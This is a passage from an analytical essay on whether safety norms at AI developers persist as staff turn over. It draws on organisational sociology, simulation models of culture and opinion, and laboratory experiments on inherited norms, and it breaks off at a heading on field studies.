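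But the expected procedures often interfere with the work or contradict one another. An organisation that followed them all might be unable to function, and one that openly abandoned them would lose its good reputation. So organisations usually keep the procedures but separate them from daily activity. Managers leave the real work to professionals, state goals vaguely, inspect as little as possible, and assume in good faith that everyone is doing their job properly. Schools were one of Meyer and Rowan's main examples. Officials carefully check teachers' certificates and pupils' enrolment, but seldom visit classrooms to see what pupils are learning.

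Decoupling therefore doesn't require anyone to lie. Whoever wrote a developer's safety framework may believe all of it, and the engineers may believe that somebody else is carrying it out. The gap between the framework and practice lasts because no one whose opinion counts checks for it. The gap can also close. At one post-communist government agency, a rule that began as ceremony came to be followed in practice after the staff changed.

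In "The Iron Cage Revisited" (1983), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same line of business become so similar. They described three routes:

- Compulsion, by law or by a more powerful organisation. Manufacturers install pollution controls because regulations require them.
- Imitation, especially when nobody knows what works. In the late nineteenth century, the Japanese government modelled its courts and police on those of France and its navy on Britain's.
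- Shared professional training. People who have studied the same subjects at similar universities, and who meet at the same conferences, tend to solve problems in the same way wherever they work.

Compulsion and imitation can easily spread a document without the conduct it describes. When several developers publish safety frameworks with the same headings, they may all have learned the same lesson, or they may have copied a form that investors and legislators now expect. We can't tell which from the similarity alone. Professional training should have a deeper effect because recruits from a field such as aviation bring habits as well as vocabulary. DiMaggio and Powell stressed that training also spreads norms through hiring, since organisations fill their important posts from the same few universities and rival firms. Selection therefore has a role even in their theory, which starts from structure.

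### The gypsum plant

Staff and rules changed together at a US gypsum plant that Alvin Gouldner's research team studied from 1948 to 1951. The plant, which he called Oscar Center, had a mine and a wallboard factory. Gouldner's *Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy* (1954) used it to examine how formal rules take hold in an organisation. Much of the later debate is about whether he identified the right cause.

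Until 1948 the manager was a lenient man known in Gouldner's study as Old Doug. He enforced few rules, and workers repaid him with loyalty and cooperation, an arrangement Gouldner called the "indulgency pattern". Then Old Doug died, and the company sent a successor, Vincent Peel, to raise production. *The Written and the Repressed in Gouldner's Industrial Sociology* (Burawoy, 1982) lists the changes Peel made. He introduced new rules and formal discipline, had supervisors watch the men more closely, and made it harder to move between jobs. He stopped workers from using the plant for private jobs and injured men from recovering on light duties in the sample room. He also replaced some of Old Doug's lieutenants, who might have resisted these changes.

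Gouldner sorted the plant's rules by who accepted them. He called the smoking ban "mock" bureaucracy because neither managers nor workers took it seriously, and people observed it only when the safety inspector visited. The rule against absenteeism was "punishment-centred", because management imposed it with penalties and the workers resented it. The safety rules were "representative", because managers and workers had agreed on them and both wanted people to follow them. Talking About Organizations' *Patterns of Bureaucracy*, a podcast's guide to Gouldner's book, adds that workers sometimes force a rule on a reluctant management too.

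The smoking ban is an example of what Meyer and Rowan later called decoupling, as Adler and Borys also observe in *Two Types of Bureaucracy* (1996). It shows how little an announced inspection can reveal, since an inspector who came to Oscar Center once a year would have found nobody smoking.

The surface workers came under tighter control, but the miners successfully resisted the imposed absenteeism rule. Gouldner attributed this to their solidarity, their beliefs, and the danger of their work, which made defiance seem legitimate. Burawoy thinks he neglected more practical reasons. Mining is unpredictable, so supervisors have to leave the men some discretion, and the miners appear to have been on group piece rates. He points out that South African mine owners ran equally dangerous mines with military discipline, because black workers there had few rights. On this view, whether staff can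 successfully resist a rule depends on their bargaining power as well as their beliefs.

Burawoy also doubts that the change of manager caused the change of rules. The plant had gone through six successions in 24 years, and only the last one disturbed the indulgency pattern, so something else must have been different about 1948. Shortly before Old Doug died, the company had begun to install new machinery worth $1.5 million, which brought faster work and closer supervision. Competition had increased since the war, and rising unemployment had weakened the workers' position. Old Doug might have had to tighten the rules himself if he had lived.

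The plant's norms stayed the same after five of the six successions, which suggests that replacing one person, even the most senior, is usually not enough to change them. They changed under the sixth manager, who had orders from above, new machines and a weak labour market to help him. If an AI developer's safety practices change after it appoints a new chief executive, observers should check what else changed that year, and whether earlier appointments had the same effect, before they credit or blame the appointment.

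Another manager soon replaced Peel, and the workers then went on a wildcat strike (one without their union's approval). They had built up grievances over broken promises, the speed of the new machines, and foremen who did workers' jobs. The settlement added still more formal rules, but many of the tensions behind the strike remained.

Adler and Borys ask why employees resent some formal rules and welcome others. The studies they reviewed seemed to contradict one another. At an electronics firm and a radio station, staff with more written rules suffered more stress and were absent more often, but forest rangers and physicians were more satisfied when their work was more formalised. Adler and Borys explain this by distinguishing "enabling" rules, which help people master their tasks, from "coercive" rules, which exist to extract effort and obedience. A test protocol that shows an engineer where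 her model fails would be enabling, while a form whose only purpose is to establish whom to blame would be coercive, and she would have every reason to fill it in carelessly.

Safety rules at AI developers may not be jointly owned as those at Oscar Center were. The gypsum workers were protecting themselves from injury, whereas most of the people a dangerous model could harm do not work at the developer. Burawoy adds that managers who agree with their workers about safety rules may still refuse to share control over how the work is organised. A rule that delays a launch affects that control and costs money. Staff and management may therefore agree much more easily on limiting who can copy a model than on who can stop its release.

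## Mathematical models of norms in organisations whose staff change

A mathematical model lets a researcher change how fast people come and go while keeping the other rules fixed. Researchers can't make a similar comparison at the gypsum plant, because they can't rerun its history with Old Doug alive and the new machines installed. But the modeller also has to decide how people in the model influence one another, and the results are only as reliable as those assumptions.

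### Splitting a change into its parts

The sum for the two imaginary companies worked because both stayed at 100 people. In a growing company joiners outnumber leavers, so each group needs its own term:

Change = (b_S − a_S) + (1 − s1)(b_J − b_S) − (1 − s0)(a_L − a_S)

Here a is the share of a group that holds the norm at the start of the year, and b is the share at the end. S, J and L stand for stayers, joiners and leavers. Stayers make up a fraction s0 of the old workforce and s1 of the new one. The share in the new workforce is the stayers' share at the end of the year plus a correction for joiners, and the share in the old workforce is the stayers' share at the start plus a correction for leavers. Subtracting the second from the first gives the formula. It is an accounting identity, so it holds for any company, whatever caused the change.

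In an invented example, a company starts the year with 100 staff, of whom 55 would object to an early launch. Twenty people leave, including 15 objectors, and 100 join. Among the 80 who stay, the share who would object rises from 50% to 60%. At the end of the year, 45% of the joiners would object.

- The stayers' change of mind adds 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10.
- The joiners take away 100/180 × (0.60 − 0.45) = 0.083.
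- The leavers take away 20/100 × (0.75 − 0.50) = 0.05.

The share of employees who would object to an early launch falls from 0.55 to about 0.517, although the people who stayed became more cautious. The number who would object rises from 55 to 93, so the head of testing could truthfully tell the board that it is higher than ever.

Like any yearly survey, the joiners' term mixes selection with socialisation, because the 45% describes recruits at the end of the year. If only 30% would have objected on their first day, hiring lowered the norm by 100/180 × (0.60 − 0.30) = 0.167, and working at the company restored half of that. If 60% would have objected on their first day, like the stayers, hiring did not lower the norm, and the whole loss of 0.083 happened on the job. The company should recruit differently in the first case and find out what happens to people after they arrive in the second.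 The formula gives the same figure for both, so the company would have to survey recruits on their first day to tell them apart.

The stayers' term is easier to interpret because it compares the same people at two dates. But the stayers might have become more cautious because of a new procedure, an accident at a rival, or the example of a cautious recruit.

### Harrison and Carroll's simulated company

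To predict an organisation's norms, a researcher needs rules for how people join, change and leave. In a 2006 article from Stanford Graduate School of Business, the organisational researcher Glenn Carroll complains that people talk about culture too loosely, predicting that one merger will succeed because the companies' cultures are alike and another because they are different. He and J. Richard Harrison had tried to be more exact in "Keeping the Faith" (1991), which describes a computer simulation of a company whose members join and leave.

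Each member of the simulated company has a score for how fully they share the culture management wants. If management wants caution, an engineer who would never launch before the tests finish might score 0.9, and one who thinks the tests are a nuisance 0.2.

A run starts with a founding group. In each period some members leave, and the company hires enough people to replace them and to grow at a rate the researchers set. The more selective the company is, the higher its recruits score compared with the average applicant. Managers then pull everyone's score towards their ideal, colleagues pull it towards the group's average, and it decays if nothing keeps it up. The researchers repeat these steps until the average and spread of the scores stabilise.

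Harrison and Carroll used the model to compare Japanese companies with long-term employment, government bureaucracies and American "arm's-length" corporations. They studied how long each kind took to reach a stable culture and how much its members still differed. Brahm and Poblete (2024) point out in *Organizational Culture, Adaptation, and Performance* that they did not model whether the culture made the organisation perform better. This gap is important for safety norms because the scores measure agreement with management, so if management wants speed, successful socialisation will make the staff less cautious.

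A much simpler calculation shows what growth and turnover do to the average. It leaves out colleagues' influence, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that recruits score *h* on arrival, that management's ideal is 1, and that staff close the gap to the ideal at a rate *k* per year, after allowing for decay. Recruits arrive steadily at a rate *r*, measured as a fraction of current staff per year, and leavers are typical of the workforce. The average then settles at

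(*k* × 1 + *r* × *h*) / (*k* + *r*),

which is a weighted average of management's ideal and the recruits' starting score. The weights are the speed of socialisation and the speed of hiring.

In this example, *h* is 0.4 and *k* is 0.3. A stable company that loses and replaces 10% of its staff a year has an *r* of 0.1. A company that doubles in size each year while losing staff at an annual rate of 20% has an *r* of about 0.9. The table gives the level at which each company settles, and how that level changes if the company socialises its staff twice as fast or recruits people who start at 0.7.

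| | Stable company | Company doubling each year |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Socialisation twice as fast | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Recruits start at 0.7 | 0.93 | 0.78 |

In the stable company, the two remedies work about equally well. In the growing company, careful hiring helps much more because so many of the staff are new. The comparison does not account for cost, and a company that needs to double its staff may not be able to find enough cautious people.

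The growing company also loses its founders' norm sooner. After two years, about 9% of the gap between the founders' average and the eventual level remains, compared with about 45% in the stable company. If the founders were unusually cautious, two years of doubling would remove most of their influence on the average, even if none of them left.

*The Dynamics of Cultural Influence Networks* (Harrison and Carroll, 2002) describes a later simulation in which every member influences every other, with the strength of each tie depending on how similar the two people are. The pattern of influence became stable even though people kept entering and leaving. Harrison and Carroll also compared setting newcomers' first ties at random with setting them by cohort. When turnover was higher, the cohort ties strengthened the network and spread influence more evenly. Developers often hire in waves, so a cohort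 might keep its norms stable in this way, but those norms could include impatience with testing if the recruits all arrived with it.

Harrison and Carroll's book *Culture and Demography in Organizations* (2021) is built on the same three components of hiring, socialisation and turnover. Most earlier work had concentrated on socialisation. That can mislead, because in the simple calculation two companies with identical training and equally persuasive managers end up at 0.85 and 0.55.

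### Whether colleagues alone can preserve a norm

Physicists and computer scientists have studied similar questions with models in which people's opinions move closer together through discussion. *Opinion Dynamics in an Open Community* gives a simple formula for what happens when newcomers with random opinions keep replacing some of the members.

Suppose that all 100 members of a community start at 0.9 on a scale where 1 is the most cautious. Every so often, ten members are replaced by recruits whose opinions average 0.5. According to the formula in *Opinion Dynamics in an Open Community* (2007), the community's average after *n* rounds of replacement is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9^*n*. It falls to about 0.69 after seven rounds and 0.55 after twenty, and eventually approaches the recruits' average of 0.5.

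Discussion doesn't prevent this, because the formula assumes that discussion brings people closer together without changing their average. If a newcomer at 0.5 and a veteran at 0.9 both move to 0.7, they agree, but their average is still 0.7. A company could have very persuasive senior staff and still lose its norm if newcomers persuade them just as much. To keep the norm, it needs newcomers who shift more than veterans do, managers who keep pushing staff towards the norm, or recruits who already share it.

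In *Opinion Transmission in Organizations* (2014), Rouchier, Tubaro and Emery used a simulation to study when an opinion can persist in an organisation that people join and leave. The simulated people are influenced mainly by those they go to for advice. Rouchier and colleagues found that an opinion can persist, but that this depends on how people choose their advisers, how open newcomers are to influence, and how fast staff turn over. Slow turnover also creates an informal hierarchy of people who have been there longest. If a recruit at an AI developer asks whether she can skip a test, she will probably pick up a different norm from a tester with five years' experience than from someone who started the same week.

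People may also ignore colleagues whose opinions are too far from their own. In *Opinion groups formation and dynamics* (2012), this tendency produces separate groups of like-minded people, which can outlast their members even though every replacement arrives with a random opinion. An AI developer might likewise have a cautious camp and an impatient camp long after the people who formed them have left. Measuring only the average opinion would not reveal this division, since a company split evenly between 0.9 and 0.1 has the same average as one where everyone is at 0.5.

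*Opinions, Conflicts and Consensus* (2012) adds a shared product, such as an encyclopedia article that many people edit. A fixed group of contributors eventually agrees on what the product should be, though in some conditions this takes exponentially longer as the group grows. If newcomers with random opinions keep arriving and contributors tolerate only small differences, the group reaches only short periods of consensus, separated by conflicts. These periods resemble the truces that Nelson and Winter described, except that they end because the people who made them have left. A release process is also a shared product, so testers at a company with high turnover may have to win the same argument about it every year or two.

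### March on turnover and knowledge

A company can agree on a safety norm that protects against the wrong danger. James March asked when an organisation's shared beliefs are likely to be correct, and found that some staff turnover can make them more accurate.

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, simulated an organisation of 50 people in a world with 30 yes-or-no facts. On each fact, a person has the right belief, the wrong belief or no opinion. The organisation also has a "code", the received beliefs it passes on through instruction and example. The code starts with no position on any of the facts. At an AI developer, the code might come to include the belief that a particular test would reveal whether a model can help build a weapon.

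In every period the people and the code change by two rules:

- Where the code takes a position and a person disagrees, he or she adopts the code's position with probability p1. A high p1 means fast socialisation.
- The code moves towards the majority view among the people who are right about more facts than the code is. It keeps its old position with probability (1 − p2)^*k*, where *k* is the number of those better-informed people who disagree with it minus the number who do not.

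If p2 is 0.5, and five of the better-informed people disagree with the code while two agree, *k* is 3 and the code keeps its position with probability 0.125. People in the simulation never check the facts themselves or learn directly from one another.

If nobody leaves, everyone ends up with the same beliefs, some of them wrong, and nothing changes after that. March found that the organisation ends up knowing more when people adopt the code slowly. Only beliefs copied from people who disagree with the code can improve it, and fast socialisation leaves few such people. A recruit who is right where the code is wrong adopts the code's belief with probability p1 in each period. If the code does not change, her chance of still disagreeing after three periods is 0.1% when p1 is 0.9 and 73% when p1 is 0.1.

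In March's model, a mixture of fast and slow learners did better than a group who all learned at the same average speed. Most of the improvement came from the slow learners, but the fast learners gained most from it because they adopted the better code. March saw no obvious reason for anyone to choose to learn slowly. The result suggests that a sceptic on a testing team who is slow to accept its norms may help her colleagues more than her own career.

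March then gave each person a fixed probability of leaving in each period and being replaced by someone with random beliefs. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, so turnover always lowered the average person's knowledge. Turnover also made the code worse when people were socialised into it slowly, because the organisation lost them before it had used what they knew. When people were socialised quickly, moderate turnover improved the code, because the newcomers' beliefs were diverse and now and then one of them was right where everyone else was wrong.

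Turnover mattered more when the facts changed. March gave each fact a 2% chance of reversing in each period. Without turnover, the organisation's code became more accurate for a while and then declined until it was no better than chance, because everyone agreed and nobody could correct it. When 10% of the staff left in each period, the code stayed moderately accurate. AI developers are closer to the case where facts change, since new models can make old tests obsolete.

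March warned that turnover would add much less knowledge if recruits' beliefs were already close to the organisation's code. Van den Steen and Schneider both expect organisations to hire such people. A developer that recruits mainly from rivals with the same ideas about testing could therefore gain little new knowledge even from high turnover.

March's second rule is harder to accept for AI safety. The code improves because it follows the better-informed people, and March can identify them because he knows the facts of his invented world. Nobody at an AI developer knows the equivalent facts about AI risks. If a test misses a rare danger, staff may not find out for years, and in the meantime managers may treat the people who launch the most successful products as the best informed. The code would then follow the wrong people, and new arrivals would not fix that. Knowledge is also different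 from a norm, since a company can understand a danger well and still launch the product.

### Other sources of new ideas

Later researchers added features to March's simulation. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* confirms that a low level of turnover helps and reduces the harm from fast socialisation. In that simulation people can also experiment on their own, which helps the organisation greatly when done in moderation.

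Walker (2018), in *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation in Bottom-Up Organizational Learning Contexts*, modelled people who learn both from the code and from one another. He concluded from exploratory runs that a little random experimentation by individuals is a better source of new ideas than turnover. If he is right, a developer with settled staff can avoid the decline in March's model by giving its testers time to try things that the protocol doesn't mention. It would also keep their experience, whereas newcomers in March's model know less than the people they replace.

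Which employees leave may matter as well as how many. At an AI developer, losing the three people who teach every new tester could damage its safety norms more than losing thirty engineers who never train anyone. Most simulations treat all members alike. *Corporate Hierarchy and Organizational Learning* applies March's model to firms with a headquarters and several units, and considers the role of corporate staff in socialising new employees.

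Brahm and Poblete question whether a strong culture must make an organisation slow to adapt. In their model, each member either copies colleagues, which takes little effort but may mean using an outdated method, or works out a new method, which takes more effort but suits current conditions. Nobody can be certain whether conditions have changed. Leaders influence the choice through the beliefs they promote and how much they value helping others.

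Brahm and Poblete found that accurate shared beliefs help people work out new methods when conditions have changed and copy one another when conditions have not. Encouraging people to help colleagues is useful up to a point, because it makes established methods easier to learn. Beyond that point, too few people look for new methods, and performance falls. A testing team that helps every recruit learn last year's protocol could be slow to notice that the protocol has stopped working.

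The two models start from different assumptions, so this result need not contradict March's view that agreement is dangerous. In March's model, people start with different beliefs, and the trade-off is between keeping those differences and removing them. Brahm and Poblete assume that members share the culture from the start. Their model therefore can't show what happens when half the staff joined this year, but it suggests that leaders who understand the danger correctly need dissenters less. Outsiders, and perhaps the leaders themselves, will find it hard to know whether that understanding is correct.

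### Growth beyond the leader's reach

Growth can also weaken a norm by reducing contact between staff and their leader. *How Corporate Cultures Coevolve with the Business Environment* (Cordes, Richerson and Schwesinger, 2009) models how cooperative and opportunistic behaviour spread in a firm. Cooperative employees do more than their contracts require, while opportunistic ones put their own interests first. Reporting a worrying test result without being asked would count as cooperative.

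Three things influence each employee: the leader's example, the attraction of opportunism, and a tendency to copy what most colleagues do. In a small firm, staff see the leader often and most of them cooperate, so the wish to fit in leads the others to cooperate too. As the firm grows, staff see less of the leader and more of their peers. Once opportunism is common enough, the wish to fit in leads staff to copy it instead, and cooperation collapses quickly.

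Cordes and colleagues connect the critical size with research suggesting that people can maintain personal relationships in groups of up to about 150. They add that the exact figure depends on factors outside their model, such as the firm's norms and its members' personalities, and that a strong shared identity can partly offset the effect of size. They also cite a review of 31 field studies that found lower performance in larger units of firms. This finding is consistent with their account, but larger units might perform worse for other reasons, such as being harder to coordinate.

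The leading AI developers passed 150 employees long ago. If the model describes them well, a norm that relied on the founder's presence may already have disappeared, unless small teams with their own leaders took over the founder's role. The model also implies that a safety norm could seem stable for years and then fail within months, so a yearly survey might detect the failure too late.

### Which assumptions fit a fast-growing developer

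March's model keeps the organisation at a constant 50 people, which suits a mature company better than one that hires more people in a year than it had at the start. In the invented company with 80 stayers and 100 joiners, stayers make up only 45% of a recruit's colleagues. If people copy whoever is around them, recruits learn mostly from other recruits.

In several of the models, people also leave at random, which makes the last term of the accounting formula zero on average. But objectors may leave first, for the reasons given in the previous section. If leavers score 0.25 above the average in the simple calculation for the company that doubles each year, the norm settles at 0.51 instead of 0.55. Recruits who start at 0.7 make a larger difference, because the company gains people more than four times as fast as it loses them. Departures would matter relatively more in a company that had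 stopped growing, or if the people who left had trained everyone else.

The assumption that recruits are random also fits AI developers poorly, because developers and applicants choose each other. Selective hiring can preserve a norm through turnover that would otherwise destroy it, but it also removes the diversity that improved the organisational code in March's model. A developer could try to keep both the norm and the diversity by hiring people who agree that launches should wait for the tests but disagree about which tests to run.

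The length of a period is the hardest part of these models to match to a real company. March's 10% turnover per period could mean 10% a month or 10% a year, so his finding about moderate turnover does not give a developer a target. The result depends on how quickly people adopt the norm compared with how quickly new people arrive. In the simple calculation, staff closed the gap to management's ideal at 30% a year. If they instead closed 70% of it in their first three months, the norm would settle at about 0.91 even in the company that doubles every year. Recruits might well learn to wait for a signature that fast, since they can see what their colleagues do. On Hodgson's account, they would take longer to approve of the practice.

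## Laboratory experiments on whether norms outlast the people who set them

Experimenters can observe how closely newcomers copy the people already there, which modellers have to assume. They start a norm among a few strangers, then replace the members one at a time, with each replacement beginning a new "generation". Because the experimenters decide who joins and leaves, these studies exclude the sorting that Schneider and Van den Steen describe and isolate socialisation.

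### A light that only seems to move

In a dark room, a small fixed point of light appears to move. People who watch it together and say aloud how far it seemed to move soon give similar distances. There is no real movement to measure, so any agreement has to come from the group.

Jacobs and Campbell (1961) used this illusion to start a false tradition. People left to themselves said the light moved about 4 inches. In one version of the experiment, three of the four members of the first group worked for the experimenters and said 15 or 16 inches. After each round of judgements, an ordinary participant replaced one of these planted members. The newcomers gave high estimates too, and later newcomers learned from them. But each guessed a little lower than the people they had learned from, so the tradition faded. Traces of it lasted four or five generations after the last planted member left.

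Jacobs and Campbell had thought that their strongest version might produce a tradition that never weakened, yet the number of planted members made little clear difference. MacNeil and Sherif, in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, suspected that the false norm was too odd to last. An uninfluenced group's estimates usually range over about 7 inches, but the planted members had kept theirs within one inch. MacNeil and Sherif therefore ran the experiment again with planted members whose estimates varied more naturally around 12 inches in some groups and 18 in others. The participants, high-school boys who did not know one another, sat in groups of four and each made 30 judgements per generation. The last planted member left after three generations, and the groups continued for eight more.

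The table shows the median estimate in those eight generations and the share of estimates still within the range the planted members had used.

| Generation without planted members | 12-inch norm: median | 12-inch norm: share in range | 18-inch norm: median | 18-inch norm: share in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11.2 in | 91% | 16.5 in | 63% |
| Second | 10.5 in | 83% | 12.5 in | 28% |
| Fourth | 9.5 in | 72% | 7.7 in | 5% |
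| Sixth | 8.2 in | 37% | 6.5 in | 1% |
| Eighth | 7.5 in | 27% | 6.0 in | 2% |

If the longest-serving member left each time, the fourth generation was the first in which nobody had heard a planted member. The 12-inch norm had outlasted everyone who learned it directly from the planted members, while the 18-inch norm had almost disappeared. Groups that never had planted members finished at 4.5 inches.

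These figures allow a rough check of the formula from *Opinion Dynamics in an Open Community*, which assumes that newcomers and veterans influence each other equally. Each generation replaced a quarter of the group, so under the formula it should have closed a quarter of the gap between the group's norm and what newcomers would say unprompted. Given the values in the first row, the 18-inch groups should have reached 6.1 inches by the eighth generation. They reached 6.0, though they fell faster than predicted along the way. The 12-inch groups should have reached 5.4 inches but were still at 7.5. Newcomers apparently gave way more than veterans did when the norm was plausible.

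There were only two groups of each kind, so the exact figures are not very reliable. MacNeil and Sherif also sat participants 16 feet from the light, twice as far as in the original experiment. They say this leaves more room for the light to seem to move. The greater distance may partly explain why their results differ from those of Jacobs and Campbell.

MacNeil and Sherif call a norm "arbitrary" to the extent that it differs from what the present members would have settled on by themselves, so a norm's arbitrariness depends on who joins. Nine days of safety tests before a launch may seem normal to a recruit from drug testing but absurd to one from a company that updates its app daily. If a developer starts hiring from the second kind of company, its norm becomes more arbitrary even if the testing period stays the same.

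They give an example from the US Army. Before the Second World War, enlisted men addressed officers in the third person, as in "Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?" Old soldiers at first taught this custom to new conscripts with some success, but after about a year of war only a few old-timers still used it. The army had taken in many people who were not professional soldiers and had made it easier for enlisted men to become officers, so here too the people and their situation changed together.

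Participants can learn almost nothing from the light on their own, so they depend on one another. MacNeil and Sherif contrast this with Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people compared the lengths of lines and could see the right answer. Even when the planted members all agreed, only about 37% of judgements in Asch's experiments showed any influence from the group. It is usually harder to tell whether a new model is dangerous than to compare the lengths of lines, so recruits to a testing team may rely heavily on their colleagues, whether those colleagues are careful or careless.

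### Easy rules and hard ones

Estimating how far the light seemed to move took no effort, whichever distance people chose. Weick and Gilfillan (1971) gave groups of three a game in which some traditions were harder work than others. The experimenter announced a target, and the players had to reach it by each offering a number from 0 to 10, without communicating, so that the three numbers added up to the target. If the target was 15, everyone might say 5.

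At least 25 procedures would work. The experimenters assigned some groups an easy one and others a complicated one, then replaced one player at a time for 11 generations. The groups that started with a complicated procedure had changed to an easier one by the fourth generation. The groups that started with an easy procedure kept it to the end, although other procedures were just as easy.

According to MacNeil and Sherif, the experimenters told each new player which procedure the group used. If so, newcomers to the complicated game heard the official rule on arrival, and their groups still abandoned it within four generations, without any pressure from customers or managers.

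A needlessly complicated safety step may therefore not last long once the people who introduced it have left. But in Weick and Gilfillan's game, the easier procedures hit the target just as well as the harder ones, and players learned at once if their numbers failed to add up. Safety tests are often laborious because the danger is hard to find. A quicker test may miss it, and the testing team may notice nothing wrong for years. So the experiment cannot show whether people would keep a hard procedure if they knew it worked better. It does suggest that developers should make necessary tests as easy to run as they can, for instance by having software start them, because staff will probably look for ways to save effort.

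### Judgements that belong to an office

Zucker (1977), in *The Role of Institutionalization in Cultural Persistence*, used the moving light again but varied how she described the situation. Some participants only heard another person's estimates. She told others that they were members of an organisation, and told a third group that the person they heard held an office in it, with the title Light Operator.

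Zucker examined how uniformly the judgement passed from one generation to the next, how well people maintained it, and how strongly they resisted an attempt to change it. All three increased with the degree of "institutionalization", which was lowest when the judgement was one person's opinion and highest when it came from someone holding an office. Zucker (1987) later wrote that institutional patterns of action have two defining features. People treat them as rules that exist outside themselves, and the patterns are part of a formal structure that does not depend on particular individuals.

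A participant who hears a stranger's estimate learns what one person thinks. If the same estimate comes from the Light Operator, it seems to be the organisation's way of measuring lights, and the next Light Operator can take it over with the job. Similarly, if Priya at an AI developer wants the tests finished before a launch, her preference may stop mattering when she resigns, but a rule that the head of testing signs before a launch also applies to her successor.

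This is the best experimental evidence here that a formal position can preserve a norm without any change in who joins. But the judgement preserved in this case was false, and participants who trusted the position were harder to correct. A test that no longer detects anything could survive in the same way, because running it is part of somebody's job. Participants may also have assumed that someone called a Light Operator knew about lights, so the experiment may partly have measured respect for expertise.

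### How many committed people it takes to change a convention

In all these experiments, newcomers joined an established group one at a time. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) asked in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* how many people must hold out for a different convention before everyone else adopts it.

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018) describes an experiment with 194 people, who were recruited online and assigned to ten groups of 20 to 30. Everyone in a group saw the same photograph of a face. In each round the software paired people at random, and both partners typed a name for the face without knowing what the other would type. Each partner earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they did not, according to the paper's supplementary materials. Nobody could see what the rest of the group was doing,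 but every group soon settled on one name.

Planted members then began to type a different name and never typed anything else. In most of the groups they had typed nothing before that. In five groups they made up at most 21% of the members, and on average only 6% of the others had adopted the new name by the end. In the other five groups they made up between 25% and 31%, and most of the others switched each time. In one pair of groups, a single extra planted member was enough to change the outcome.

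Centola and colleagues explain the sudden change with a model in which a player types whichever name she has seen most often in roughly her last 12 encounters. The model predicted about 80% of participants' choices. If 15% of a group always type "Mary", the chance that Mary makes up more than half of a given player's last 12 encounters is about 0.07%. If 25% do, the chance is about 1.4%, or twenty times as high. Each player who switches makes others more likely to see the new name and switch too.

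This is the strongest experimental support for changing a norm by bringing in new people. It also shows why counting the new people can understate their effect. About three-quarters of each successful group were ordinary participants, and most of them changed their behaviour, which would not have happened without the planted members. In the accounting formula for a growing company, that change would appear in the stayers' term and look like socialisation.

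If a company of 100 hires 34 people, about a quarter of its workforce is new. A company that doubles every year reaches that share in five months. But to overturn a norm, the recruits would all have to want the same change and never give way. An engineer who objects to early launches but agrees to one when her manager pleads with her isn't committed in Centola's sense. The same result implies that recruits who always launch on schedule could overturn a cautious norm if they made up a quarter of staff.

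Centola and colleagues do not expect the 25% threshold to hold everywhere. Earlier theoretical work put the threshold as low as 10%, while studies of women in corporate leadership suggested 30% or 40%. In their model, the threshold rises to 40% if people remember their last 100 encounters.

The size of the minority needed also depends on which convention people prefer. In the experiment, neither name was better. Simulations in the supplement suggest that if people like the new convention twice as much as the old one, a committed minority of less than 10% can be enough. If they like the old one twice as much, a minority can still win but has to be larger. For example, if most engineers find waiting for tests tedious, a few colleagues who never wait might undo a norm of waiting. Establishing that norm in a company used to launching early would take many more people committed to it.

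### Newcomers who bring a better routine

A recruit who knows a better way of working may be too outnumbered to impose it. Kane, Argote and Levine (2005) studied what happens when one person changes groups. Students worked in small groups on a production task, and each group learned a routine for it. One member then moved to another group, bringing a routine that was either better or worse than the one in use there. The experimenters led some groups to see themselves and the newcomer as part of one larger unit, and others to see the newcomer as an outsider.

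The groups were most likely to adopt the newcomer's routine when it was better than their own and they shared an identity with the newcomer. Without a shared identity, they tended not to adopt even a better routine. Kane extended the work in *Unlocking Knowledge Transfer Potential*, again moving a member between groups but also varying how easily people could see a routine's merits. When the merits were hidden, a routine was more likely to spread between groups that shared an identity than between groups that didn't.

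The benefits of safety practices are often hard to see, because a careful test that finds nothing looks much like wasted time, and nobody sees the disaster that a test prevents. A tester who arrives from aviation may therefore need her new colleagues to regard her as one of them before her methods have much effect. A developer that puts its safety recruits in a separate building with a separate reporting line could lose much of the benefit of hiring them, although the separation might protect them from pressure to conform.

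Rao and Argote (2006) compared groups with and without turnover. Some groups had specialised roles and set procedures, while others organised the work as they liked. Turnover harmed the performance of the structured groups less. Their newcomers could step into a defined job, whereas a member who leaves a loosely organised group takes away more of the knowledge of who does what.

The result agrees with Nelson and Winter's account, in which a routine survives because colleagues supply the cues. However, the experiment measured how well groups performed a task, not what they thought they ought to do. A developer with clear roles might keep producing test reports on time through heavy turnover while its staff stopped caring what the reports found.

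### What a laboratory leaves out

The participants in these experiments did not risk their careers. Centola's players could lose 10 cents on a mismatch, but never more than they had already won. His planted members held out because they were assigned to, so the experiment can't show how many employees would do the same if it meant losing a bonus or a promotion. If few would, a company in which 40% of staff say they object to early launches might have far fewer committed objectors than the threshold.

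Participants in these experiments also couldn't give each other orders. Centola and colleagues tested a theory about people who have no more power than anyone else and gain influence through commitment. At a developer, a chief executive can overrule a committed quarter of the staff in order to launch, or adopt their rule before they reach a quarter. Even the Light Operator in Zucker's experiment had only a title, with no power to promote or dismiss anyone.

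Participants also had little chance to give reasons. Weick and Gilfillan's players could not communicate, and Centola's could exchange only names. A tester at an AI developer can tell a recruit about a model that passed four tests and failed the fifth, and the story might preserve a norm that would fade if the recruit only copied her. She can also refuse to approve a launch or complain about a colleague who skipped a test, whereas the participants who judged the light faced no such sanctions.

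MacNeil and Sherif accept that their participants cared little about the judgements they inherited. They point out that political and religious attitudes can persist for generations, even after those attitudes stop serving the people who hold them. Engineers who joined a company because they fear what AI could do might also hold on to a safety norm, in which case it would decay more slowly than the norms in the experiment did.

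The experiments probably overstate how long a norm lasts when keeping it puts a group at a disadvantage. None of the groups had to choose between keeping its norm and meeting a deadline, or saw a rival get ahead by dropping it. Weick and Gilfillan's complicated procedure came closest to such a norm, since it took more effort than the easy ones, and it soon disappeared.

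## Statistical field studies that separate the person from the workplace

Economists and sociologists have used years of work records from cardiologists, financial advisers and windscreen fitters to estimate how much of people's conduct comes from who they are and how much from where they work. Unlike the participants who judged the moving light or typed a name for a face, these workers could lose their jobs over what they did. Most of the conduct studied has little to do with safety, so the results are better evidence of how the two mechanisms operate than of how strong each would be at an AI developer.

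### Following people who change jobs

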